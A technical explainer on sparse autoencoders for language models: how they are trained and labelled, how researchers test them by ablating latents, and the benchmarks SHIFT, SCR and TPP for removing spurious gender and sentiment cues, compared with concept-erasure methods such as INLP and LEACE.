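# Testing sparse autoencoders by intervention: concept removal, unlearning and spurious-correlation removal

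## Sparse autoencoders, their labels and the case for testing them by intervention

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which each layer of the model updates. These numbers encode information about the text, such as that its subject is a nurse or that the next word should be in German, but the information is hard to read because a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each vector in the set will match one concept that a person can name.

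If a sparse autoencoder's features do match concepts, editing them should make it possible to remove gender information from a classifier that recognises professions, or to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without affecting its knowledge of history. Since 2024, several groups have built tests of this.

### How an SAE works

In its basic form an SAE has two steps, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write like this, with x for the activation vector:

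h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result, h, is a much longer list than x, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and the value h_j is the activation of latent j. The bottom line is the decoder. Each latent j has a column d_j in the matrix W_D, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

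Training looks for the weights that make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The term ‖h‖₁ is the sum of all the activations, which grows when the SAE uses more latents or uses them more strongly, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts such as "gender" or "virology", so if separate concepts end up in separate latents, that is a side effect of the penalty.

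An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0, a measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token. The widest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves use about 65,000 latents to represent activation vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At that width and an L0 of 80, about one latent in 800 is active on a token, on average.

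Most later architectures change how the SAE described above, called a ReLU SAE, enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies that limit across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold learned for each latent. A Gated SAE computes separately which latents are active and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each is trained to reconstruct the vector on its own. This pushes broad concepts into the small dictionaries and leaves the detail to the remaining latents.

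### Labels and how researchers score them

The latents of an SAE are labelled after training, each with a short description of what it responds to. People can write these labels, but an SAE can have millions of latents, so a language model usually writes them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collect short texts on which a latent is active, mark the tokens that activate it, show 40 such texts to a language model and ask what they have in common. They put the cost at about $200 per million latents.

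Researchers check the label by giving it to a second language model, without the evidence behind it, and asking the model to predict where the latent will activate. In detection, the model predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the oldest of these methods, it estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

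Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection for their auto-interp score. GPT-4o mini writes each latent's label from the texts with the highest activations and others sampled in proportion to their activation. The test set for each latent holds 14 sequences: ten random ones, two that activate the latent most strongly, and two sampled in proportion to activation. A model is given the label and the shuffled sequences, and picks out those that should activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of its picks.

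In an invented example, latent 512 has the label "parts of sailing boats". Its four activating sequences are a race report, a rigging manual, a harbour scene from a novel and a brochure for construction cranes that mentions a "jib". The ten random sequences, none of which activates the latent, include recipes, court rulings and an account of a battle between steamships. The judging model correctly picks the race report, the manual and the harbour scene, but it misses the crane brochure and wrongly picks the steamship battle. It is right on 12 of 14 sequences, so the label scores 0.86.

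That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that answered "no" to all 14 would be right ten times and score 0.71, whatever the label. The choice of texts matters too. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest activations are concise and specific but miss much of what activates a latent weakly. The crane brochure is the kind of text such labels miss.

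### What a latent responds to and what it changes

The label "parts of sailing boats" can be read as a claim about inputs, that latent 512 activates when a text mentions masts and keels. The 14 sequences test this claim. The label can also be read as a claim about effects, that removing the latent will make the model write less about boats and amplifying it will make the model write more. Correct predictions of activation, however many, do not establish the claim about effects.

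This is because the encoder determines when a latent activates, while the latent's effect depends on its decoder direction and on everything that later layers compute from it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that the decoder fixes the immediate change in the activation vector, but not how that change propagates through the rest of the model. A causal claim about a latent therefore needs an intervention, which involves altering the latent, running the rest of the model and measuring the difference.

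A latent's effect on the model's output can differ greatly from what its inputs suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that activates mainly on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label that mentioned only business would describe the inputs accurately but mislead anyone who amplified the latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent that activates on the word "primary". When it was strongly amplified, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose inputs have no simple description, but which makes the model produce words about reputation.

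### Three ways to alter a latent, and the linear probe

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so replacing x with x̂ already disturbs the model before anyone has touched a latent. Karvonen and colleagues get round this in several of their tests by computing the error x − x̂, changing the chosen latent, decoding, and adding the error back. Hoang and colleagues take a different route and compare two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without. Either way, what remains is the effect of the latent itself. With the error added back, the common interventions come down to simple arithmetic on the original vector:

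| Intervention | What happens to latent j | New activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | its activation becomes 0 | x − h_j d_j |
| Clamping to −c | its activation becomes −c, but only where it was active | x − (h_j + c) d_j |
| Steering | a multiple α of its direction joins the vector | x + α d_j |

Suppose latent 512, which responds to boats, has an activation of 6 on the word "mast". Zero-ablation subtracts 6 times the latent's direction. Clamping the latent to −20 subtracts 26 times its direction. This is much more disruptive, because a ReLU latent can never be negative, so no ordinary text produces such a contribution through that latent. Neither intervention does anything on a recipe, where the latent is inactive, whereas steering changes the model's activations there too.

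Researchers also clamp latents to high positive values, for the same purpose as in steering. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) cites an early example from a one-layer model, where clamping the latents for Arabic text to a high value made Arabic output more likely.

Some benchmarks measure the effect of an intervention on the model's own answers. Others use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, for example from biographies of nurses and professors. For an activation vector x, the probe computes w·x + b, with weights w and offset b, and classifies x by whether the result is above or below zero. Zero-ablating latent j changes this result by exactly −h_j (w·d_j), so a latent affects the probe only if it is active and its direction has a component along w. Probes therefore let researchers find the latents that bear on a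 concept, and measure the effect of removing them, with little computation.

### Why ablation can leave part of a concept behind

Concepts often don't have a single latent each, which complicates all of this. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied two reasons for this, using a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a word.

One problem is feature splitting, in which a concept spreads over several narrower latents. In an SAE for the earliest layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Ablating only one of them would remove only part of the concept "starts with L". This kind of gap is at least easy to see, since both latents have sensible labels.

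Feature absorption is harder to detect. Another SAE trained on the same model has a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S". It activates on most such words but not on "short". A different latent, for the word "short" itself, activates there and carries both the word's meaning and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The large effect disappeared when they removed the latent's component along a "starts with S" probe before ablating it.

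Absorption can lower the training loss. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". An SAE with a clean latent for each concept needs both latents on the word "short", each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same vector alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good and L0 falls. Chanin and colleagues observed the same effect in a toy SAE with four artificial concepts. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

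This makes it hard to remove a concept completely without removing other information. Ablating the "starts with S" latent leaves the information in place for "short" and an unpredictable set of other words. Ablating the "short" latent as well removes it for that word, but also removes the word's meaning. Karvonen and colleagues prefer zero-ablation for some of their tests because setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if the set contains all the latents that carry it, whereas pushing hard on a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

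### From reconstruction scores to SAEBench

Absorption also shows a problem with judging SAEs by their training objective, as most proposals for new architectures have done. Researchers would plot reconstruction quality against L0 and call the SAE with the better curve an improvement. But absorption lowers L0 without worsening reconstruction, so the curve improves while the latents become harder to interpret and use. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE of infinite width, which could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent. It would explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table with an entry for each vector. Auto-interp scores don't solve the problem, since they often fail to separate one architecture from another and concern only the inputs. Researchers therefore want downstream tests, in which they try to do something with the latents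 and check whether it worked.

SAEBench is the largest collection of such tests, and Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures. Four of its eight metrics alter no individual latent: loss recovered (the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when x̂ replaces x), the auto-interp score, sparse probing (which trains a probe on only one, two or five latents) and a measure of feature absorption. The other four intervene on latents. The unlearning metric clamps latents to negative values to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. RAVEL transfers latent values from one entity to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, to test whether the model will place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) zero-ablates the latents behind a misleading cue that a classifier relies on. Targeted probe perturbation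 (TPP) zero-ablates the latents of one class and checks whether the probes for other classes lose accuracy. Unlearning and RAVEL score the model's answers after the intervention. SCR and TPP score linear probes on stored activations, which takes minutes per SAE but does not show whether the model's own behavior would change.

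## Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

If nearly all the professors in a classifier's training data are men and nearly all the nurses are women, the classifier can learn to tell men from women instead of professors from nurses. Gender is then a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Testing the classifier on male nurses and female professors reveals the problem.

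Most remedies need labelled examples in which the cue doesn't match the label, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wanted a method that works without such examples, which don't always exist. In some tasks, each class comes from its own data source, so source and class always coincide. They also worry that, with advanced AI systems, good behavior and behavior that merely wins approval might get the same label on every example people can check. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), relies on a person who examines the latents behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those irrelevant to the task.

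### A person reads the latents

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on two sets drawn from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly and the labels don't indicate which of the two a classifier should learn. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so testing on it shows which of the two the classifier learned.

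The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. Its input was the model's penultimate-layer activations, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. After training the probe on the ambiguous set, Marks and colleagues used SAEs at several places in every layer to find the latents that affected it. For each latent, they estimated how much the probe's loss would change if the latent's activation were zero. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent, so they approximated it from the gradient of the loss at ten points between zero and the actual activation. Only 67 latents had an estimated effect above the chosen threshold.

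They then inspected all 67 latents. To see what each latent responded to and what it affected, they looked at the texts from a general corpus that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to the task and zero-ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe with the ablations in place, again on the ambiguous set.

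The results on the balanced set are below. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
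| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Half of the balanced set is male professors and female nurses, for whom an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. For the other half, an answer that is right about one is wrong about the other, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 150%. For the original classifier (top row) they add up to 149.3%, so it was right about the profession of 99.3% of the people who fit the stereotype and only 24.5% of those who didn't. By the same arithmetic, SHIFT without retraining gives 92.5% and 84.5%. The ablation lowered profession accuracy by about 7 points on the stereotypical half and raised it by 60 on the other.

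Retraining closed the rest of the gap to the oracle, a classifier trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels. The retraining data were just as misleading as before, so the probe could have learned to rely on gender again if much of the gender information had remained usable after the ablation.

Concept bottleneck probing is the only competitor in the table that, like SHIFT, needs no labels separating gender from profession. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the task, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and gave the classifier only each biography's similarity to each keyword. This method requires a person to decide in advance what is relevant, whereas SHIFT has a person inspect what the classifier uses and identify what is irrelevant. SHIFT's profession accuracy was about 5 points higher overall and 8 points higher for the worst group.

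A skyline is a reference point that uses information the method doesn't have. For the latent skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's labels to find and ablate the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Choosing latents by human judgement gave the same average accuracy and was 13 points more accurate on the worst group. This may be because some latents with a large effect on gender also carry information about the profession, which a person inspecting them would notice but which isn't considered when ranking them by their effect on gender.

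The neuron skyline does the same with 55 of the model's own neurons and performs much worse. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Human raters they recruited from a community of machine learning researchers gave the most influential latents for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

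SHIFT worked very well here, but the test was easy. It used one tiny model and one pair of professions, and the cue was gender, which any reader would recognise at once. Many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT can remove a cue that nobody knew about beforehand. In this experiment, though, the people judging the latents had planted the cue themselves. They could recognise gender latents, but the experiment didn't test whether they would spot a cue they had no reason to suspect.

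### Replacing the reader with a score

A procedure that needs a person to read dozens of latents is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the procedure and turned the result into the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, which SAEBench adopted the following year.

Each test needs texts with two binary labels. Besides Bias in Bios, Karvonen and colleagues used Amazon Reviews, where every review has a product category and a star rating. They used the star rating to label sentiment as positive or negative. As in SHIFT, they built a balanced set with all four combinations of labels and a biased set with only two, such as male professors and female nurses.

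The biased probe is a linear probe trained on the biased set. It has to pick up both signals to some degree, because a probe that ignored gender would have no bias to remove. Whether it did depended on training details such as batch size. With a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy on gender was below 55%, barely above chance, while a smaller batch size led the probe to use the two signals more evenly. The test was also restricted to class pairs for which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both labels.

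**Attribution scores.** To find the latents that matter to a probe, they compute a score for each latent j:

I_j = (w · d_j)(h̄_j⁺ − h̄_j⁻)

Here w is the probe's weight vector, d_j is the latent's decoder direction, h̄_j⁺ is its mean activation on texts with the concept, and h̄_j⁻ is its mean activation on texts without it. The latent adds h_j(w · d_j) to the probe's output, so the score is the difference in its average contribution between the two groups of texts.

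For example, suppose two invented latents both have w · d_j = 0.5 for a probe that detects biographies of women. One activates on "she" and "her", with a mean activation of 4 for women and 0.2 for men, so its score is 0.5 × (4 − 0.2) = 1.9. The other activates on commas, with a mean activation of 3 for both groups. Its score is zero because it shifts the probe's output by the same average amount for women and men. The formula is exact when the probe reads the same layer as the SAE. Otherwise, the score needs a gradient approximation like the one in SHIFT.

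**Choosing the latents.** One of the two versions of this step follows SHIFT closely but replaces the human reader with a language model. It selects the N latents with the largest absolute attribution scores for the biased probe. Because that probe uses both gender and profession, the list includes latents for both. For each latent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the five texts that activate it most and the five tokens it promotes most, then rates how strongly the latent relates to each concept from 0 to 4. The procedure ablates only the latents that Claude rates as unrelated to the intended concept, here profession.

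The other version selects latents without a language-model judge, which avoids the judge's cost and possible biases. Karvonen and colleagues train another probe to predict the spurious label, gender, and ablate the N latents with the largest attribution scores for that probe. SAEBench uses this version. Scores with and without the judge correlate at 0.81 in the 2024 paper.

As Karvonen and colleagues note, choosing latents with a gender probe corresponds to the latent skyline in the table above and requires the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without, which makes it a larger change than it may seem. A high score therefore shows that a small group of latents carries most of the gender information the probe uses and little of the profession information. It does not show whether a person could have found that group by inspecting the latents.

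**Ablation.** The procedure sets the chosen latents to zero and gives the altered vector to the biased probe. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, so if S is the set of chosen latents, the probe receives

x − Σ_{j∈S} h_j d_j

Any gender information that the SAE failed to capture therefore stays in the vector, where the probe can still use it.

**The score.** The final score compares three accuracies on the balanced set, all for the intended label:

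SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The score is (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base), where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label. Suppose a biased probe identifies the profession correctly for 62% of the biographies, ablation raises this to 80%, and the oracle reaches 95%. The score is then (0.80 − 0.62) / (0.95 − 0.62), or about 0.55, so the ablation restored a little over half of the accuracy lost to the cue. A score of 0 means the ablation did not change accuracy, and a negative score means it lowered it.

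Applied to the results of Marks and colleagues, this formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining, 0.69 for concept bottleneck probing and 0.44 for the neuron skyline. The latent skyline also gets 0.86, although its worst-group accuracy is 13 points below SHIFT's. SCR averages over the four groups, so it doesn't show when an ablation raises accuracy in one group and lowers it in another.

SAEBench averages over eight class pairs to make the score less dependent on any one of them:

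| Dataset | Class pairs | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher | gender |
| Amazon Reviews | software / electronics; books / CDs and vinyl; toys and games / industrial and scientific; office products / pet supplies | sentiment |

It runs the test with N set to 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and uses 20 for its main results because a person could still inspect 20 latents by hand. Nobody knows the right number. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly, and found that the larger model needed a larger N. This is a sensible way to make the test separate SAEs, but it doesn't show how many latents a good SAE should devote to a concept.

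### What the 2024 experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on 200 million tokens each, for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and added JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. The best ablations changed the biased probes a great deal. The table gives accuracies on the balanced sets before and after ablation, in each case for the SAE that did best:

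| Model | Class pair | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | professor / nurse | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M | architect / journalist | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | professor / nurse | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | architect / journalist | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

The Gemma rows show the opposite change. Probes on the larger model relied mostly on profession, even though the biased set made gender just as predictive, so there was little gender bias to remove. To get a measurable effect, Karvonen and colleagues instead ablated the profession latents and checked whether the probe became better at identifying gender. This tests equally well whether latents separate two concepts, but it no longer demonstrates debiasing. Removal was also less complete for one pair. After ablation, the Gemma probe could still tell professors from nurses 65%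 of the time, whereas the Pythia probes were within 3 points of chance on gender. Profession may be harder to remove because it shows in many different words, from "patients" to "tenure", while gender shows mainly in pronouns and names.

On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with N at 50 and Claude as the judge, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than ReLU SAEs. These two types did best at an L0 between 20 and 100. The comparison between TopK and ReLU is more trustworthy than the one between JumpReLU and ReLU, because Karvonen and colleagues trained the TopK and ReLU SAEs themselves on the same amount of text, while the JumpReLU SAEs came from elsewhere. The pattern held on Amazon Reviews and with the gender-probe method of choosing latents, and the Pythia experiments gave similar results. The researchers left Pythia out of the Amazon tests because its probes were poor at identifying product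 categories.

They also scored the SAEs at several points during training. After the first 10% of training, or 20 million tokens, the SAEs had already reached 85% of their final score on average. The score rose further after that, as it should if it measures something that training improves.

Another experiment went back to the original SHIFT setting, with Pythia-70M, professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues had spread their ablations over SAEs at many places in the model. Karvonen and colleagues compared that arrangement with smaller ones by the profession accuracy that each could reach:

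| SAEs available for ablation | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| 16 ReLU SAEs (embedding and layers 0–4) | 88 |
| ReLU SAE on the embedding only | 86 |
| ReLU SAEs on layers 0–4, without the embedding | 84 |
| One TopK SAE on layer 4 | 90 |

Karvonen and colleagues stress the last row, in which a single TopK SAE beats 16 of the older type. In the embedding row, ablating embedding latents alone gained 27 of the 29 points that the full set of ReLU SAEs gained. The embedding is the model's initial vector for each token, before any layer has taken the context into account, so a latent there can respond only to individual tokens. Most of the gender cue in this task therefore seems to come from particular words, and deleting "she", "he" and first names from the biographies might have removed much of it. The professor and nurse task is good evidence that SAEs isolate gendered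 words, but weaker evidence that they isolate gender as an abstract concept.

Other researchers have since adopted the task. For example, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it on Bias in Bios to evaluate several SAEs used together.

### Methods made for erasing a concept

Removing gender from activation vectors was an established research problem before anyone tried it with SAEs. Concept erasure methods take vectors labeled by gender and compute an edit that makes gender unrecoverable, at least by a linear classifier, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

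Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender. The classifier's weight vector w is the direction it reads gender from, and INLP removes that direction from every vector x:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

The classifier can no longer detect gender, since w · x′ = 0 for every text. But other directions may carry information about gender, so INLP trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings (a single fixed vector for each word). A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can combine directions nonlinearly, still reached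 85.0%.

To debias a classifier, they apply the projection to the inputs to its last layer and then retrain that layer, much as SHIFT retrains its probe. They also found that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable within one profession, such as nursing. So in each round they train the gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

Thirty-five rounds remove up to 35 directions, and some of these will contain other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbs the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and three other institutions, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, which includes the usual ones, if and only if the average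 vector is the same for every class. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear classifier's average output for women is its output for the average of their vectors, and by Jensen's inequality its average loss on women can't be lower than if every woman had that average vector. The same holds for men, so if the two averages are identical, the classifier can't do better than giving everyone the same output.

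To erase gender, then, it is enough to make the two averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest possible edit. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with gender, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the general formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x) δ,  with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ)

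where δ is the difference between the average vectors for women and men, μ is the overall average, and Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the covariance matrix. If the data contain equal numbers of women and men, s is +½ for the average woman and −½ for the average man, so subtracting s(x)δ moves both to μ. LEACE needs no repeated training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction in the rescaled space for a concept with two values. The same paper cautions that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking people by gender. It also describes a variant, SPLINCE, which adds the requirement that the edit preserve the covariance between the vectors and the task's own label.

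These methods can't solve the problem that SHIFT was built for. In the ambiguous set every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the difference between the average woman and the average man is also the difference between the average nurse and the average professor. LEACE would make the averages equal and leave a linear classifier unable to tell the professions apart. The within-profession refinement of INLP fails too, because no profession in the set contains both men and women. SHIFT avoids this problem because a person can see that "née" and "RN" are about different things even when both appear only in the examples of nurses.

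SAEBench's version of SCR chooses latents with a probe trained on gender labels. Anyone who has those labels for data like the balanced set could use them to fit LEACE instead. LEACE would probably do well, because after erasure the biased probe's average output on the data used to fit the eraser would be the same for women and men. Ablating SAE latents doesn't guarantee this, because the latents were learned without reference to gender and the ablation removes only N of them. Ablation does have the advantage of leaving vectors unchanged wherever the chosen latents are inactive, whereas LEACE shifts almost every vector at least slightly.

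Karvonen and colleagues state that their aim was to use erasure tasks to measure progress on SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure methods, and their 2024 paper doesn't report a score for INLP or LEACE. There doesn't seem to be a published direct comparison of SAEs with either method from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on erasure tends to compare erasure methods with one another. *MUtE* (2026), for instance, compares its eraser with five others, including LEACE, on removing gender from Bias in Bios, and none of the five uses an SAE.

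Research on concept erasure gives an idea of how hard the problem is under a stricter test. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which limits the number of dimensions that remain after erasure. In one series of runs, tightening the limit from 200 dimensions to 50 cut gender accuracy from 85.7% to 69.0%, but it also cut profession accuracy from 76.8% to 67.9%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a much better trade-off, with about 74% profession accuracy at a gender accuracy of around 56%, which is roughly chance on its data. At that gender accuracy, an earlier method, Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at 56% or 61%, depending on the version.

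Comparing these figures with SHIFT's 88.5% and 54.0% doesn't show that SAEs work better, because the models, the data and the meaning of "gender accuracy" all differ. Evaluations of erasure train new classifiers to recover gender from the edited vectors, and *MUtE* uses small neural networks for this. SHIFT and SCR measure only the output of a classifier meant to predict something else. An ablation could get a perfect SCR score by stopping the biased probe from using gender, even if a new probe trained on the same ablated vectors could still recover it.

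## Removing or changing one concept while leaving related concepts alone

SCR needs texts with two labels, such as profession and gender, that researchers can make coincide. Few datasets have a suitable second label, so SAEBench's SCR scores cover only two spurious cues, gender and sentiment. To cover more concepts, Karvonen and colleagues introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP) in the same 2024 paper. TPP works on any text dataset with several classes. It measures whether ablating a few latents lowers the accuracy of the linear probe for one class without affecting the probes for the others.

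### How TPP works

SAEBench runs TPP on five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and on five product categories from Amazon Reviews, among them electronics and musical instruments. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, train a linear probe to tell texts of that class from a random mix of the others.
2. Rank the latents by their attribution score for that probe, computed as in SCR, and select the N highest.
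3. Zero-ablate the selected latents and measure the accuracy of every probe. Five classes give 25 accuracies, five for the class whose latents are missing and 20 for other classes.
4. Average the drops in accuracy on the target classes and subtract the average drop on the others.

SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of the attribution score, but TPP keeps the sign. A latent for law firms might have a large negative score for the dentist probe, because it is evidence against the person being a dentist. Ablating it would not help remove the concept of dentistry and would probably harm the attorney probe. TPP therefore ablates only latents with positive scores for the target class.

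If A_j is the accuracy of the probe for class j before any ablation, and A_{i,j} is its accuracy after ablating the latents selected for class i, the score is

TPP = mean_{i=j}(A_j − A_{i,j}) − mean_{i≠j}(A_j − A_{i,j})

Here is an invented example with three classes. Each number is a drop in accuracy.

| Latents ablated | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Accountant probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
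| Attorney | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Accountant | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The on-target drops are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18, which average 0.24. The six off-target drops average 0.04, so the TPP score is 0.20. Most of the off-target drop is between attorneys and accountants, whose biographies probably share vocabulary about clients and firms.

The published formulas differ from the one above in two ways. Both papers print the change in accuracy, A_{i,j} − A_j, which is negative when accuracy falls, so getting a positive score requires flipping the sign. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a worked example in which the changes are negative and the reported score is positive. The 2024 paper also uses maxima where SAEBench uses means. The maximum of several negative changes is the smallest drop, so applying the 2024 formula literally to the table above would give 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17. Using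 the largest drops would give 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The means are easier to interpret and use all the measurements.

Even an SAE that separated the classes perfectly would have a TPP score far below 1. If half the test texts are about dentists, a probe that can no longer detect that topic is still right about half the time. A perfect ablation would therefore lower the accuracy of a 95% accurate probe by only about 45 points. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between about 0.25 and 0.34 for a group of BatchTopK SAEs on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, with 20 latents ablated per class.

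### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues use SCR and TPP to test for completeness, where a small set of latents captures a whole concept, and isolation, where different concepts have different latents. In TPP, a large on-target drop is evidence of completeness and a small off-target drop is evidence of isolation.

The final score is the average drop in the target probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes' accuracy, so SAEs with different faults can score the same. An SAE scores 0.10 if its ablations lower the target probe's accuracy by 0.12 and the others' by 0.02, which would mean that it isolates concepts well but captures them incompletely. It also scores 0.10 if the drops are 0.35 and 0.25, which would mean that the ablations remove much else along with the target concept. Both averages are needed to tell which fault an SAE has.

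Zero-ablation is preferred over steering because it better tests completeness, meaning whether the chosen latents carry the whole concept. Suppose ten latents each add 1 to the output of the dentist probe for a biography, and the probe's offset is −3. The output is 7, so the probe classifies the person as a dentist. Zero-ablating three of the latents lowers the output to 4, and the classification stays the same because the other seven still carry the concept. If a researcher instead clamps the same three latents so that each contributes −5, the output falls to −11 and the classification flips. The three latents then appear to carry the whole concept, although they carry less than a third of it. Steering along their directions with a large enough negative multiple would have the same effect.

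Zero-ablation isn't a perfect test of completeness either. With an offset of −8 in the same example, the output would start at 2, and removing three latents would be enough to flip it. A drop in accuracy shows only that the remaining latents no longer push the probe's output past its threshold, and they may still contain information about the concept.

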